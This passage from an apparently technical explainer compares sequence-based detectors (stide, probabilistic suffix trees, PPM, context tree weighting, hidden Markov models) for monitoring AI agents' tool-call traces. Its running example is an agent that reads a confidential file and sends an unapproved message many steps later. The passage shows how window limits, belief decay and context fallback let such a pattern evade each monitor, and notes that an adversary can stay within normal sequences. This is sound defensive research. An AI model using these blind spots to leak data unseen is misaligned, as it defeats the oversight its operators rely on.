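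Still, sendmail traces are far from random. Lee and Xiang tested their classifier on normal traces left out of training, and it made far fewer errors on these than on attack traces. If the traces were random, it would have been wrong about 52 times out of 53 on both. Some of the drop in their entropy curve probably reflects real regularity, but a curve computed from the training data alone can't show how much. Measuring prediction error on runs left out of training avoids this problem, but it doesn't reveal the length of an unknown attack's shortest minimal foreign sequence. Tan and Maxion left open whether conditional entropy could help choose the window for detectors that use probabilities.

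### Why longer windows cause false alarms

With *d* possible actions, there are *d*ᵏ possible sequences of length *k*. An agent with 20 tools has 400 possible sequences of length two, 64 million of length six and about 10 trillion of length ten. A run of 500 steps contains 495 windows of length six, so 10,000 harmless runs would cover less than 8% of the 64 million even if no window ever repeated.

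Stide can work despite this growth because programs use very few of the possible sequences. Hofmeyr and colleagues' sendmail store contained 1,318 sequences of length ten, out of about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ that are possible with 53 system calls. According to Forrest and colleagues, programs are this regular because most of them run code that doesn't change and makes its system calls at fixed places. A language model chooses an agent's actions anew for each task, so agents' short sequences are probably more varied.

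Adding detail to each step makes the number of possible sequences grow even faster. Lee and Xiang tried including the name of the file or other object that each call used. Because full names would have made the data very irregular, they reduced each name to one of three labels: system, user or other. This lowered the error rate slightly, but by their measure the gain didn't justify the extra computing time. For the agent with 20 tools, marking every action as internal or external would give up to 40 symbols and about 4.1 billion possible sequences of length six.

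Tan and Maxion wrote that a window longer than necessary takes more computing power but doesn't reduce accuracy. That is true for catching attacks, but longer windows also produce more false alarms when the training data is incomplete. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, measured this on named, a program that looks up internet addresses. They trained detectors on 21 days of its normal activity and counted mismatches over another 12 days. They compared whole sequences, as in stide, with the older method of storing pairs of calls and the distance between them:

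| Window length | False alarms per day, whole sequences | False alarms per day, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 34 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 307 | 3.9 |
| 32 | 1,534 | 7.1 |

When the sequence length increased from 6 to 32, false alarms from whole sequences rose about 170-fold. A factor of about five arises automatically, because one unfamiliar call can cause mismatches in 32 windows instead of six. Most of the rest comes from normal sequences that the detector had not yet seen. The number of stored sequences rose from 958 to about 48,900, but the larger set was still far from complete.

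Learning pairs takes much less data than learning whole sequences. With 20 tools and a window of 32, there are 20 × 20 × 31 = 12,400 combinations of two tools and a distance. The detector accepts any sequence in which each earlier call forms a familiar pair with the latest one, even if the full sequence is new. This prevents many false alarms but makes the detector less sensitive to some attacks.

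Some recent detectors for AI agents also avoid storing raw windows. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes detectors that summarize a run in ten features, such as its length, the variety of tools and the share of calls that write data. These detectors need little training data, but none of those three features depends on the order of the steps. Another detector, TraceAegis, learns templates from agents' traces and checks new traces against them. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), it scores well but needs labeled templates for each scenario.

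### What a window misses in the running example

In the running example, the agent reads a confidential file (r), does 50 steps of other work (w) and then sends an external message (e) without approval. Suppose stide has learned from plenty of harmless runs. In some of them the agent reads a confidential file and sends nothing, and in others it sends messages without having read one. With a window of six, the store contains these sequences, among others:

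- r w w w w w
- w w w w w w
- w w w w w e

Stide finds no mismatch in the harmful run at any window length up to 51, because every window between its r and its e also appears in the normal runs. A 52-step window covers the whole pattern, which is a minimal foreign sequence, so stide marks a mismatch when the agent proposes e. If the agent does one more step of ordinary work before sending the message, the 52-step window misses the pattern too. The window must be at least two steps longer than the stretch of ordinary work between r and e.

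The Markov detector with a short window does no better here, because its window no longer includes the r either. A language model that judges only the last few steps has the same limitation, however capable it is. These misses can occur without any deception, but an adversary who knows which sequences are normal can also deliberately stay within them.

A 52-step window works in the toy example only because the example represents all other work with the same symbol. If the agent could use any of 20 tools at each of the 50 steps in between, there would be about 10⁶⁵ ways to fill the gap. Unless the agent's work was very repetitive, almost every long window from an honest run would be new, and stide would flag it.

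One way to reduce this problem is to skip most of the steps in the window. Inoue and Somayaji tested windows of 32 calls in which the detector compared only six randomly chosen positions. On the named data, false alarms from whole sequences fell from 1,534 a day to about four, and one known attack produced a similar number of mismatches with and without skipping. In the running example, though, the positions compared would have to include the one where the r falls.

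Storing pairs covers every position in the window. A pair detector with a 52-step window would flag the harmful run if no e in its training data had ever come exactly 51 steps after an r, regardless of the steps in between. But agents often read files and send messages for legitimate reasons, so a large enough training set will probably include a legitimate read 51 steps before a legitimate message, and the detector will then accept that pair. With too little data, it will flag harmless pairs because they are new. An r more than 51 steps back is also outside this detector's window.

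## Variable-order Markov models

Some steps need more history than others to predict, but a fixed window has the same length at every step. In English text, a q alone is enough to predict a following u, but the s in "there was" is much easier to predict from the eight characters before it than from the "a" alone. A variable-order Markov model uses long context strings (runs of preceding symbols) where the training data support them and short ones elsewhere. It can use more history than a fixed-order model trained on the same data, but only for sequences that occur often in honest runs.

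### Growing a suffix tree

*The Power of Amnesia* (Ron, Singer and Tishby, 1996) gives an algorithm that learns such a model as a probabilistic suffix tree, whose nodes are context strings. The root is the empty string, and each branch adds one earlier symbol to the front, so the node w can have the children rw, ww and ew. Every node holds a probability for each possible next symbol. To make a prediction, the model starts at the root and follows the branch for the most recent symbol, then the one before it, and so on until no branch matches. It uses the probabilities at the last node it reaches.

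The algorithm builds the tree in three stages:

1. **Candidates.** It collects the strings, up to a maximum length, that occur often enough in the training data. Leaving out rare strings keeps their number from growing exponentially.
2. **Comparison with the parent.** A string's parent is the same string without its oldest symbol. The algorithm keeps a string if some next symbol is clearly more likely after it than after its parent. It also keeps all the shorter strings on the path to the root.
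3. **Smoothing.** It gives every next symbol a small minimum probability, because a single event with probability zero would make the log-loss infinite.

The algorithm tests candidate strings up to the maximum length, even when shorter ones fail the comparison. In one of Ron and colleagues' examples, a source emits bits, and the last bit alone doesn't help predict the next one. However, the next bit is 0 with probability 0.75 after 00, and 1 with probability 0.75 after 10. A learner that stopped after testing the string 0 would miss this pattern.

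Ron and colleagues trained a tree on the Bible without Genesis, using 27 symbols (the letters and the space) and a maximum context length of 30. The tree had fewer than 3,000 nodes. The model they derived from it had 432 states, with context strings ranging from two characters, such as "qu", to eight or nine, such as "shall be" and "there was". On Genesis, the model's log-loss was 18% lower than that of a fixed third-order model with 19,683 states. A complete ninth-order model would need about 7.6 trillion states.

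They also proved that if such a tree generated the data, their algorithm can learn a close approximation of it. The time and data required grow only polynomially with the number of states, the maximum length and the size of the alphabet. This guarantee helps little if the true source has an enormous number of states.

### A small tree and its anomaly scores

Suppose an agent's honest runs contain 1,300 steps in the running example's alphabet: 1,000 w's (ordinary work), 100 r's (reading a confidential file) and 200 e's (sending an external message). A w follows every r and every e. In these runs the agent never sends a message two steps after reading a confidential file. The counts after w are:

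| Context string | Occurrences | Next is w | Next is r | Next is e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1,000 | 700 | 100 | 200 |
| rw | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| ww | 700 | 470 | 70 | 160 |
| ew | 200 | 140 | 20 | 40 |

In this example, context strings have a maximum length of two, and a string stays in the tree if some next symbol is at least 1.2 times as likely after it as after its parent. The string rw passes because the probability of w rises from 70% after w to 90% after rw, a ratio of 1.29. The string ww fails because its largest increase is for e, from 20% to 22.9%, a ratio of 1.14. The next-symbol probabilities are the same after ew as after w, so ew fails too. The single symbols r, e and w all pass when compared with the root. The tree therefore has four context strings besides the root, while a complete second-order model would have nine.

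A monitor can score each step by its surprise, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the tree gave to what the agent did. If the minimum probability is 0.001, a message after rw scores 10 bits. A message after ww scores 2.3 bits, because the tree falls back on the figures for w. A threshold of 8 bits would flag only the first message.

The monitor should apply the threshold to single steps, because an average over a long run would hide the difference.

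This smoothing rule has a weakness in anomaly detection. A message after rw would still score 10 bits if rw had occurred only five times in training, even though messages might then be absent by chance.

### Prediction by partial match

Prediction by partial match (PPM), a method from data compression, accounts for the amount of evidence. It begins with the longest context string, up to a maximum order. If the next symbol has followed that string before, PPM computes its probability from the counts. If not, PPM drops the oldest symbol from the string, repeats the check, and multiplies the result by an "escape" probability.

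*On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (Begleiter, El-Yaniv and Yona, 2004) describes a common variant, PPM-C. Suppose a string has been followed by a symbol *N* times, with *m* different symbols among them. A symbol that followed it *n* times gets probability *n*/(*N* + *m*), and the escape gets *m*/(*N* + *m*).

For example, PPM-C can estimate the probability of d after "ra" from the word "abracadabra". Only c has followed "ra", and only once, so the escape to the shorter context "a" has probability 1/2. After "a", b has occurred twice and c and d once each, so d gets 1/7. The probability of d after "ra" is therefore 1/2 × 1/7, or about 7%. A refinement called exclusion raises this slightly by leaving c out of the second count, since the escape has already ruled it out.

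In the small example, two different symbols have followed rw in 100 occurrences, so the escape has probability 2/102. Exclusion then removes w and r, which leaves e as almost the only possibility, so a message after rw scores 5.7 bits. If rw had occurred only five times, followed by four w's and one r, the score would be 1.8 bits. That is slightly below the 2.1 bits for a message after ww, so the monitor would rate the suspicious message as more ordinary. Escape rules exist to save bits in compression, and according to Begleiter and colleagues, none has a principled justification.

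### Averaging over all trees

Context tree weighting avoids choosing one tree. It averages the predictions of every possible tree up to a maximum depth. With two symbols there are 26 such trees at depth three and 458,330 at depth five, but a simple recursion handles them all at once. For each string *s* below the maximum depth, the method computes

*P*(*s*) = ½ *P*₀(*s*) + ½ ∏ *P*(child of *s*)

Here *P*₀(*s*) is the probability of all the symbols that followed *s* in the data if the same set of probabilities applies to all of them. The product is their probability if the tree splits them according to the symbol before *s*. At the maximum depth, only *P*₀ remains. In the basic version, each symbol is a yes or a no, and an answer that occurred *n* times out of *N* has an estimated probability of (*n* + ½)/(*N* + 1).

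Each tree's starting weight is therefore one half raised to the number of its nodes shallower than the maximum depth. Smaller trees start with more weight, so a larger tree must predict better to end up with as much. The average's total log-loss over the sequence exceeds the best tree's by at most one bit for each such node in the best tree.

For larger alphabets, Begleiter and colleagues used a "decomposed" version that breaks the choice of the next symbol into yes-or-no questions. In the small example, one question is whether the next step is e. Encoding the answers after w takes about 727 bits with one set of probabilities, and about 701 bits after splitting w into rw, ww and ew. The difference of nearly 27 bits favours the split by about a hundred million to one, and the comparison doesn't require choosing a ratio such as 1.2.

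The three methods score the two messages as follows, in bits:

| Method | e after ww | e after rw |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix tree, minimum probability 0.001 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| PPM-C with exclusion | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Context tree weighting | 2.1 | 7.7 |

All three would catch the message, but a threshold that suits one method may not suit another.

### How much order helps in compression

Decades of work on compression provide evidence on how much context helps a model predict, because log-loss in base 2 is the number of bits per symbol that a good compressor needs. PPM's inventors used a maximum order of four because computers of the time had little memory. Later users raised it to five or six and, as Begleiter and colleagues report, found that compression began to get worse beyond that. *A Normal Sequence Compressed by PPM\* but not by Lempel-Ziv 78* (2020) likewise reports that gains generally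 stop at order five. Most long strings have occurred only once or twice, if at all, so PPM either relies on tiny counts or uses extra bits to encode one escape after another.

Begleiter and colleagues used the training data to select the maximum order for PPM-C, which was five for most English text files. It averaged about nine across a text collection that also contained programs and binary files, 16 for music, and under two for proteins. An order of 16 covers only about one and a half notes of the music, because they wrote each note as a string of digits and punctuation, such as "83:120:240:". Similarly, 16 characters of an agent's log may not cover even one command.

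Some later methods removed the maximum order. PPM\* looks for a context string that has always been followed by the same symbol, and otherwise uses the longest string that has occurred before. In a comparison that Begleiter and colleagues cite, PPM\* needed 2.34 bits per character on a standard collection of files, about 3% fewer than the 2.42 that PPM-C needed with a maximum order of nine.

The sequence memoizer also has no maximum order, but it combines long and short strings differently. It treats the probabilities after a string as a variation on those after the string's parent, so evidence about one string also informs predictions after related ones. *Lossless compression based on the Sequence Memoizer* (Gasthaus, Wood and Teh, 2010) reported 2.12 bits per character on the same collection, against 2.24 for context tree weighting and 2.16 for PPMZ, an improved version of PPM. Both the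 sequence memoizer and PPM\* allow context strings of any length, so the sequence memoizer's advantage of about 9% over PPM\* must come from using those strings better.

The original memoizer allows unlimited context, but its storage grows in proportion to the length of the input, which makes it unsuitable for endless streams (Bartlett, 2011). It also compressed less well than the best PAQ programs of its time, which mix many predictors. On a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, the memoizer produced a 20.8-megabyte file, while the best PAQ program produced one of 16.2 megabytes.

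*Infini-gram* (2024) applied the idea to a trillion tokens of text, using context strings of any length, and found that the resulting predictions can improve neural language models. An operator's collection of honest agent runs will usually be far smaller, so long strings will have far fewer matches.

### The best predictors were not the best classifiers

A monitor has to tell harmful runs from harmless ones, and good compression does not guarantee that. Begleiter and colleagues tested this with six algorithms: the suffix tree, PPM-C, context tree weighting in a binary and a decomposed version, and two relatives of the Lempel-Ziv compressor used in many common file formats. The simpler of the two, LZ78, cuts a sequence into phrases, each made of an earlier phrase plus one more symbol. It splits "abracadabra" into a, b, r, ac, ad, ab and ra. The other, LZ-MS, cuts the sequence several times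 from different starting points and lets phrases overlap, so it collects more strings from the same data.

Each algorithm trained on the first half of each of 18 text files and 285 pieces of music, then predicted the second half. The researchers tested classification on proteins, which are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid. Biologists group proteins into "folds" by their three-dimensional shape. Each algorithm trained one model per fold and assigned a new protein to the fold whose model gave it the highest probability.

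| Algorithm | Text, bits per symbol | Music, bits per symbol | Proteins, bits per symbol | Proteins, wrong fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed context tree weighting | 3.02 | 1.21 | 1.94 | 18% |
| PPM-C | 3.03 | 1.30 | 1.92 | 19% |
| LZ-MS | 3.20 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 14% |
| Binary context tree weighting | 3.34 | 1.49 | 2.64 | 24% |
| Suffix tree | 3.52 | 1.59 | 2.88 | 24% |
| LZ78 | 3.76 | 2.00 | 3.84 | 23% |

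(The suffix tree's protein figures come from a modified version, which did not finish every problem.)

LZ-MS was a mediocre predictor, yet it made the fewest errors in all seven classification problems. LZ78 predicted proteins far worse than binary context tree weighting but classified them about equally well. Begleiter and colleagues suggest that a single model can cause classification errors by fitting proteins from other classes too well, and that LZ-MS may be less prone to this because it has no fixed maximum order, but they did not test this explanation. A team choosing a monitor should compare candidates by how well they separate harmful runs from harmless ones, not by log-loss.

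In another of their experiments, the algorithms trained on the first half of a single protein and predicted its second half. None of them beat a table of how common each amino acid is in general. The table needed 4.19 bits per symbol, and the best algorithm needed 4.48. Proteins often consist of several parts with different statistics, so one part is a poor guide to the next. Long agent tasks also have phases, so a monitor trained only on the research phase of a run might flag normal programming steps as suspicious.

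### Finding genes

Biologists use variable-order Markov models in GLIMMER, a program that finds genes in microbial DNA. DNA has four bases, and stretches that encode proteins have somewhat different statistics from the rest. *Exploration of multivariate analysis in microbial coding sequence modeling* contrasts GLIMMER with GeneMark, which uses a Markov model of fixed order five. A higher order can describe the sequence more accurately, but it leaves less data for estimating each probability, so the estimates become less reliable.

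Longer strings quickly become rare. In a million bases, each of the 1,024 strings of five bases occurs about 1,000 times on average, but each of the 65,536 strings of eight occurs only about 15 times. GLIMMER uses an interpolated Markov model, which combines the predictions of several orders instead of using only one. GlimmerHMM, a related program for human and other complex genes, uses interpolated models of order eight, according to *JIGSAW, GeneZilla, and GlimmerHMM*.

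GLIMMER can collect its own training data. In *Sequencing and Analysis of the Pseudomonas fluorescens GcM5-1A Genome*, it picked out long, non-overlapping candidate genes from the new genome, trained on them, and then searched for the remaining genes. *Bioinformatics in microbial biotechnology* reports that its accuracy on microbial genomes is 95 to 97%.

Gene finding is a favourable case, though, because every base in a gene adds a little evidence. Ron and colleagues trained one suffix tree on genes of the bacterium *E. coli* and another on the DNA between genes. The second tree gave the higher probability for 90% of test sequences from between genes, and all the errors were on sequences shorter than 100 bases. In the running example, only one step is revealing, so a longer run adds no further evidence.

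### Variable lengths in intrusion detection

Stide detects intrusions using a fixed-length window of system calls. Eskin, Lee and Stolfo, in *Modeling System Calls for Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Window Sizes*, argue that the length should vary because programs run through fixed stretches of code separated by branch points. The ideal window is just long enough to show where in the code the program is. A longer one crosses more branch points, so it occurs less often and adds little information.

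Sometimes a branch changes only one call. Eskin and colleagues give the example of ioctl, mmap, *open*, mmap, unlink and ioctl, mmap, *close*, mmap, unlink. Their model can put a wildcard in the middle position and pool the evidence from both sequences. Like context tree weighting, it averages over many trees, here with different context lengths and wildcard positions.

They first measured conditional entropy for windows of one to ten calls, training on one half of the data and testing on the other. For most programs, the entropy fell to a minimum and then rose as the window grew, and windows with low entropy generally detected attacks better. Testing on separate data thus avoids the illusion that Tan and Maxion exposed with their random streams.

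Eskin and colleagues then compared their model with stide and with predictors that used fixed windows of three, five and seven calls. Their model did best on most of the seven data sets. But the fixed-window predictors also generally beat stide, even at similar lengths. They attribute this to scoring by probability instead of counting mismatches. Variable length therefore accounts for only part of their model's improvement over stide. The data sets were small, with 1 to 26 attack traces each.

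Wespi, Dacier and Debar (2000), in *Intrusion Detection Using Variable-Length Audit Trail Patterns*, took a different approach that did not use probabilities. They recorded a file-transfer server during 487 functional tests and searched the logs for event sequences that occurred more than once. From 167,187 such patterns, they selected 71 that together covered all the training logs. Stide-like tables needed 396 patterns of length six or 702 of length ten.

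To check a new log, Wespi and colleagues' detector tries to cover it with known patterns placed end to end, and raises an alarm if too many consecutive events remain uncovered. It fully covered 47 of 65 normal sessions, whereas each fixed-length table fully matched only 11. All three methods detected all seven attacks, but the variable-length patterns separated attacks from normal sessions by a much wider margin. Every attack left at least 13 consecutive events uncovered, while normal sessions left at most four. The thresholds were chosen using the same 65 sessions, so the absence of false alarms there is weak evidence that other sessions would not trigger them.

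The detector accepts familiar blocks in any order. If one block reads a confidential file and another sends a message, an agent could run them one after the other, and familiar blocks would still cover every event.

Suffix trees can also forecast a harmful pattern before it is complete. *Complex Event Forecasting with Prediction Suffix Trees* (Alevizos, Artikis and Paliouras, 2021) presents a system in which a user describes a pattern, such as a fraudulent series of card payments or two ships on a collision course. An automaton tracks how much of the pattern has occurred, and a suffix tree estimates how likely the rest is to follow. High-order trees gave more accurate forecasts than low-order models. They were slower, but the system still typically handled tens of thousands of events per second.

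Alevizos and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which predicted the most likely future events and checked whether they completed the pattern. It almost always failed because harmful patterns are rare, so the most likely future events hardly ever complete one.

### Reaching back to the confidential file

In the running example, a variable-order model can connect the e to the earlier r only if its tree contains r followed by 50 w's. This is a single branch 51 symbols deep, but learning it still takes a great deal of data.

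Suppose 1% of the steps after 50 w's are messages, but none are when an r comes just before those w's. A branch for the r and the 50 w's then saves only log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits, on each honest example of that sequence. Under context tree weighting, a tree with this branch starts about 150 bits behind the empty tree. It therefore needs over 10,000 honest examples to outweigh the empty tree, unless the shorter strings along the branch also improve the predictions.

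The suffix tree may never accept the branch, because its comparison with the parent checks whether some next symbol becomes clearly more likely, and here the evidence is that messages disappear. Every other symbol becomes only about 1% more likely, while Begleiter and colleagues required a change of 5%. Their version of the test also accepts a symbol that becomes less likely, but only if its probability stays above some minimum, which excludes a symbol that never occurs. A designer who wants to use the tree for monitoring would have to change this test.

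The problem gets much worse when the work between the two steps varies, because each different sequence of steps between them needs its own branch. Suppose 40 of the 50 steps in the gap are always the same and each of the other ten can use either of two tools. That already gives 1,024 sequences, and collecting 100 honest examples of each would take over 100,000 in total. Gaps of other lengths need more branches.

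When a filling is new, the model drops the oldest symbols, starting with the r, until it reaches a string that appeared in its training data. It then predicts as if the agent had never read the file, so the message gets an ordinary score. Stide with a long window would flag the new filling whether or not an r came before it. The variable-order model raises fewer false alarms than stide on varied work, but it misses the harm. It assumes that later symbols in a context string matter more than earlier ones, as Gasthaus and colleagues state explicitly for the sequence memoizer.

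These models handle long fixed routines much better. Wespi and colleagues found that over half of the server's process logs began with the same string of 40 events. If an agent always runs the same 50-step build script between reading and sending, only one sequence of steps separates the two, and honest runs may contain that sequence thousands of times.

Simplifying the log can also shorten the gap. Wespi and colleagues replaced consecutive copies of the same event with one. This would turn r, 50 w's and e into r, w, e, which the small tree above can detect. However, it works only if the steps in between are identical, and it destroys other evidence. For example, in a log that records only the type of action, six consecutive payments to one supplier would become a single payment.

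With wildcards like those of Eskin and colleagues, a branch could require an r exactly 51 steps back and ignore the 50 steps in between, which would cover every possible filling of that length. If the agent did one more step of work before sending the message, the monitor would need another branch.

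## Hidden Markov models

A variable-order model needs a separate branch for every way an agent might fill the steps between reading a confidential file and sending a message. A hidden Markov model (HMM) instead summarizes the past as probabilities over an unseen state, such as whether the agent has read confidential data, so the variety of the steps in between matters much less. But these probabilities can gradually lose information about the earlier read while the agent does other work, and an HMM can only track facts that its states represent.

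### Turning observations into a belief

An HMM treats a sequence as the output of a process that is always in one of *n* hidden states. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it by three sets of numbers:

- the starting probability of each state
- the transition probability *a*ᵢⱼ that the process moves from state *i* to state *j*
- the emission probability *b*ⱼ(*o*) that state *j* produces observation *o*

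The next state depends only on the current one, and each observation depends only on the state that produces it.

For the running example, suppose a monitor has two states and these probabilities:

| State | Next: clean | Next: has read | Produces w | Produces r | Produces e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Has read confidential data | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

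Ordinary work (w) is equally likely in both states. External messages (e) are one-twentieth as likely in the second state, because honest agents seldom send anything outside after reading confidential data. Only the second state produces r, so the agent is already in that state at the step when it reads the file.

The monitor's belief is a probability for each state. After every step, the monitor updates it with the forward algorithm:

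1. **Predict.** For each state *j*, multiply the old belief in every state *i* by *a*ᵢⱼ and add up the results.
2. **Correct.** Multiply the predicted belief in *j* by *b*ⱼ(*o*), where *o* is what the agent did, and rescale so that the beliefs add up to 1.

As a formula:

new belief(*j*) ∝ *b*ⱼ(*o*) Σᵢ old belief(*i*) × *a*ᵢⱼ

The forward algorithm accounts for every possible path through the hidden states without listing them. With two states, a 500-step run has 2⁵⁰⁰ paths, but the monitor stores only two numbers, one for each state.

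In the harmful run, the r raises the belief in "has read" to 1. The next w lowers it to 0.99, because the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the state and the w is no evidence either way. After 50 w's, the belief is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. In the harmless run, which starts with a w, the belief is about 0.04 at that point. A monitor that raises an alarm when the agent proposes an e and the belief is above 0.5 would catch the harmful run, but it would miss the same harm if the gap were longer than about 70 steps.

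The result depends heavily on the chance of staying in the second state. If that chance is 0.9 per step, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, of the belief remains after 50 steps, and the two runs look almost the same. If the state is permanent, none of the belief is lost, even over 5,000 steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori make the worst level permanent in their Markov chain over labelled risk levels, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

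In this small model, a clean agent has a 0.1% chance per step of entering the "has read" state without producing an r. Because that state never ends, ordinary work doesn't lower the belief that the agent is in it, and after 500 steps without an r the belief reaches 39%. Adding a third state for the act of reading prevents this, provided that state always produces an r and is the only way into "has read".

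The monitor also has to check a message against the belief computed before the correction step. In the harmful run, the message (e) lowers the belief that the agent is in the second state from 0.61 to 0.07, because messages are rare in that state and the algorithm treats this one as evidence that the agent was clean.

Scoring the message by its surprise avoids this mistake, but the fading still lowers the score. The message e would score 9.7 bits straight after the read and 6.9 bits after the 50-step gap, compared with 5.7 bits in the harmless run.

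### How fast an HMM forgets

Ye, Ma and Qian (2017), in *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications*, describe this fading in general. Suppose two monitors use the same HMM and see the same steps, but start with different beliefs. Under certain conditions, the distance between their beliefs shrinks exponentially. If it shrinks by a factor ρ per step, the number of steps *B* after which only a fraction ε of the difference remains is about

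*B* = ln ε / ln ρ

In the running example, ρ is 0.989 during a stretch of w's, so the difference falls to 1% of its initial size after about 416 steps. With a 0.9 chance of staying in the second state, this takes about 43 steps. For most HMMs, ρ has no simple formula, so Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates it numerically. In one of their examples, which has three states and noisy observations, beliefs from every possible starting point were nearly identical after 40 steps.

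When an HMM forgets its early observations, working with only the last *B* observations instead of the whole sequence saves computing time. A monitor that uses such an HMM can therefore do little more than one that sees only the last *B* steps. The earlier result, that a window of (log₂ *n*)/ε steps is enough, concerns average prediction error and holds even for HMMs that never forget.

The exponential forgetting depends on the process being able to reach every state from every other state. A state that the process never leaves breaks this condition, so it can preserve a fact indefinitely.

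McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, separate the effect of the transitions from that of the observations. They measure how much the rows of a probability table overlap. For two rows, the overlap is the sum of the smaller entries in each column, and the table's coefficient δ is the smallest overlap between any two rows. The difference between two beliefs shrinks on average by at least the factor

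(1 − δ(transitions)) × (2 − δ(emissions))

per step, provided this is below 1. In the running example, δ is 0.011 for the transitions and 0.981 for the emissions. The factor is 0.989 × 1.019, or about 1.008, so there is no guarantee of forgetting. If the chance of staying in the second state is 0.9, the factor is 0.916, and the monitor loses at least 8% of the difference per step on average.

The second term can exceed 1 because a new observation sometimes pushes two beliefs further apart. In one of McDonald and Yüksel's examples, the expected distance rises from 0.30 to 0.37 after a single observation.

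Forgetting an old belief does no harm if later steps keep revealing the state. An agent that has read customer records may later mention customers' names, and each mention would restore the belief. The running example is hard because the 50 steps of ordinary work contain no such traces.

### States with a set duration

A fixed chance of staying in a state implies a distribution of durations that few phases of real work follow. If the chance is 0.99 at each step, the state lasts 100 steps on average, but its most likely duration is one step.

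In a semi-Markov model, each state has an explicit distribution of durations. When the process enters a state, the model draws a duration from that distribution, and the state then produces that many observations. For example, if a research phase always lasts between 60 and 80 steps, a monitor that detects its start can rule out its ending within the next 50 steps. However, the monitor has to store more, because it must track how long the process has been in each state. With two states and durations of up to 500 steps, it may need 1,000 numbers instead of two.

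Modeling a state's duration works for phases such as research or testing, but not for having read a confidential file. The agent can leak what it read at any later point, so a state that lasts indefinitely describes the risk better, though approval, or deleting the data, could still end it.

### Why training can miss the state that matters

If the hidden state is labelled at every step, training consists of counting how often each transition occurs and how often each state produces each observation. Without labels, the usual method is the Baum-Welch algorithm. It starts with a guess at all the probabilities, uses them to estimate these counts, recalculates the probabilities from the estimates, and repeats.

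Baum-Welch improves the fit to the data at each round, but it can settle on a poor solution. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the starting values are very important in practice, and that speech researchers often set the structure by hand. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025), Baum-Welch settled on poor solutions even though the researchers gave it the correct structure, and a language model that only read the sequence predicted the next observation better. Restarting from several guesses can help. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), Baum-Welch performed strongly, even on short sequences, with 10 random starts of up to 200 rounds each.

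Baum-Welch also creates a problem for a monitor because it fits all the training steps together, so common behavior counts most. Warrender and colleagues saw this when they trained HMMs on lpr, a printing program. Longer documents cause more pairs of "read" and "write" calls, and randomly initialized HMMs used most of their states to model the number of pairs, which made them less likely to recognize the intrusion. Accuracy improved when the researchers set up a loop of one read state and one write state before training, which left the other states free to model other behavior.

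Training on honest runs also gives a poor estimate of how long "has read" should last. If an agent's steps look the same 20 steps after a read as they did before it, a model that has returned to "clean" fits the data as well as one that has stayed in "has read". A designer can prevent the return by setting the probability of moving from "has read" to "clean" to zero before training. Baum-Welch never changes a transition probability of zero, because it multiplies each estimated count by the old probability.

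### Keeping one's place across a long gap

Biologists use HMMs to recognise patterns whose parts are far apart. Proteins in the same family share certain stretches in the same order, but the number of amino acids between those stretches varies. In *Hidden Markov Models in Computational Biology* (1994), Krogh, Brown and colleagues tested HMMs on three such patterns, including the globin family and the EF-hand, a calcium-binding motif.

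Biologists call this design a profile HMM. It has three kinds of state for each position in the shared pattern:

- a match state, which produces the amino acids typical of that position
- an insert state, which can repeat to produce any number of extra amino acids
- a delete state, which produces nothing and skips the position

An insert state can keep the model at the same point in a pattern for a long time. If its chance of repeating is 0.99, each extra amino acid lowers the score by only 0.0145 bits, and 50 of them lower it by about 0.7 bits. A match at a position that always has the same amino acid adds about 4.3 bits compared with a random guess among 20, so one such match more than offsets the 50 extra amino acids. When the process leaves the insert state, it moves on to the next part of the pattern, not back to the beginning.

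The running example fits this design, with r and e as matches and the w's as insertions. In a review of the field, Eddy lists large libraries of profile HMMs among the main advances. A security team could similarly keep a library of known harmful sequences that allows for ordinary work between the parts of each sequence.

The fixed order is a limitation, however. Bejerano, Seldin and colleagues write in *Markovian Domain Signatures* that HMMs built on aligned sequences have difficulty with proteins whose parts have no common order. The *combination* pattern has no fixed order either. An HMM can handle this with one state for each subset of the pieces seen so far, which takes eight states for three pieces but over a million for 20.

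Gene finders such as GlimmerHMM use hidden states to track whether the current stretch of DNA encodes protein, belongs to an intron that interrupts the coding DNA, or lies between genes. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three bases, and an intron can begin in the middle of a group. The gene finder must therefore store, perhaps across thousands of bases, whether zero, one or two bases of the group came before the intron. It does this with three copies of the intron state, one for each possibility.

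### Suffix trees against HMMs on protein families

Bejerano and Yona (2001), in *Variations on probabilistic suffix trees*, compared HMMs with the variable-order models of the previous section. They used 170 protein families from the Pfam database and trained one model per family on four-fifths of its members. Each model then scored every protein in a large general database. The researchers set the threshold where the number of outsiders above it equalled the number of family members below it, and counted the members above it:

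| Method | Family members found |
|---|---|
| Suffix tree | 90.7% |
| Suffix tree with data on amino-acid substitutions | 91.7% |
| HMM trained on unaligned sequences | 96.7% |
| HMM trained on aligned sequences, partial matches allowed | 96.0% |
| HMM trained on aligned sequences, complete matches only | 91.5% |
| BLAST, a standard search by similarity to one protein (average) | 78.5% |

The counts include the proteins used for training, so all the trained models look somewhat better than they would on new data alone. Some HMM programs crashed on a few families. Bejerano and Yona acknowledge that the comparison favours HMMs, because Pfam used HMMs to define the families.

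Training a suffix tree took about half an hour on average, compared with two hours for an HMM on unaligned sequences. Searching the database took about five minutes with a suffix tree, compared with several hours with an HMM.

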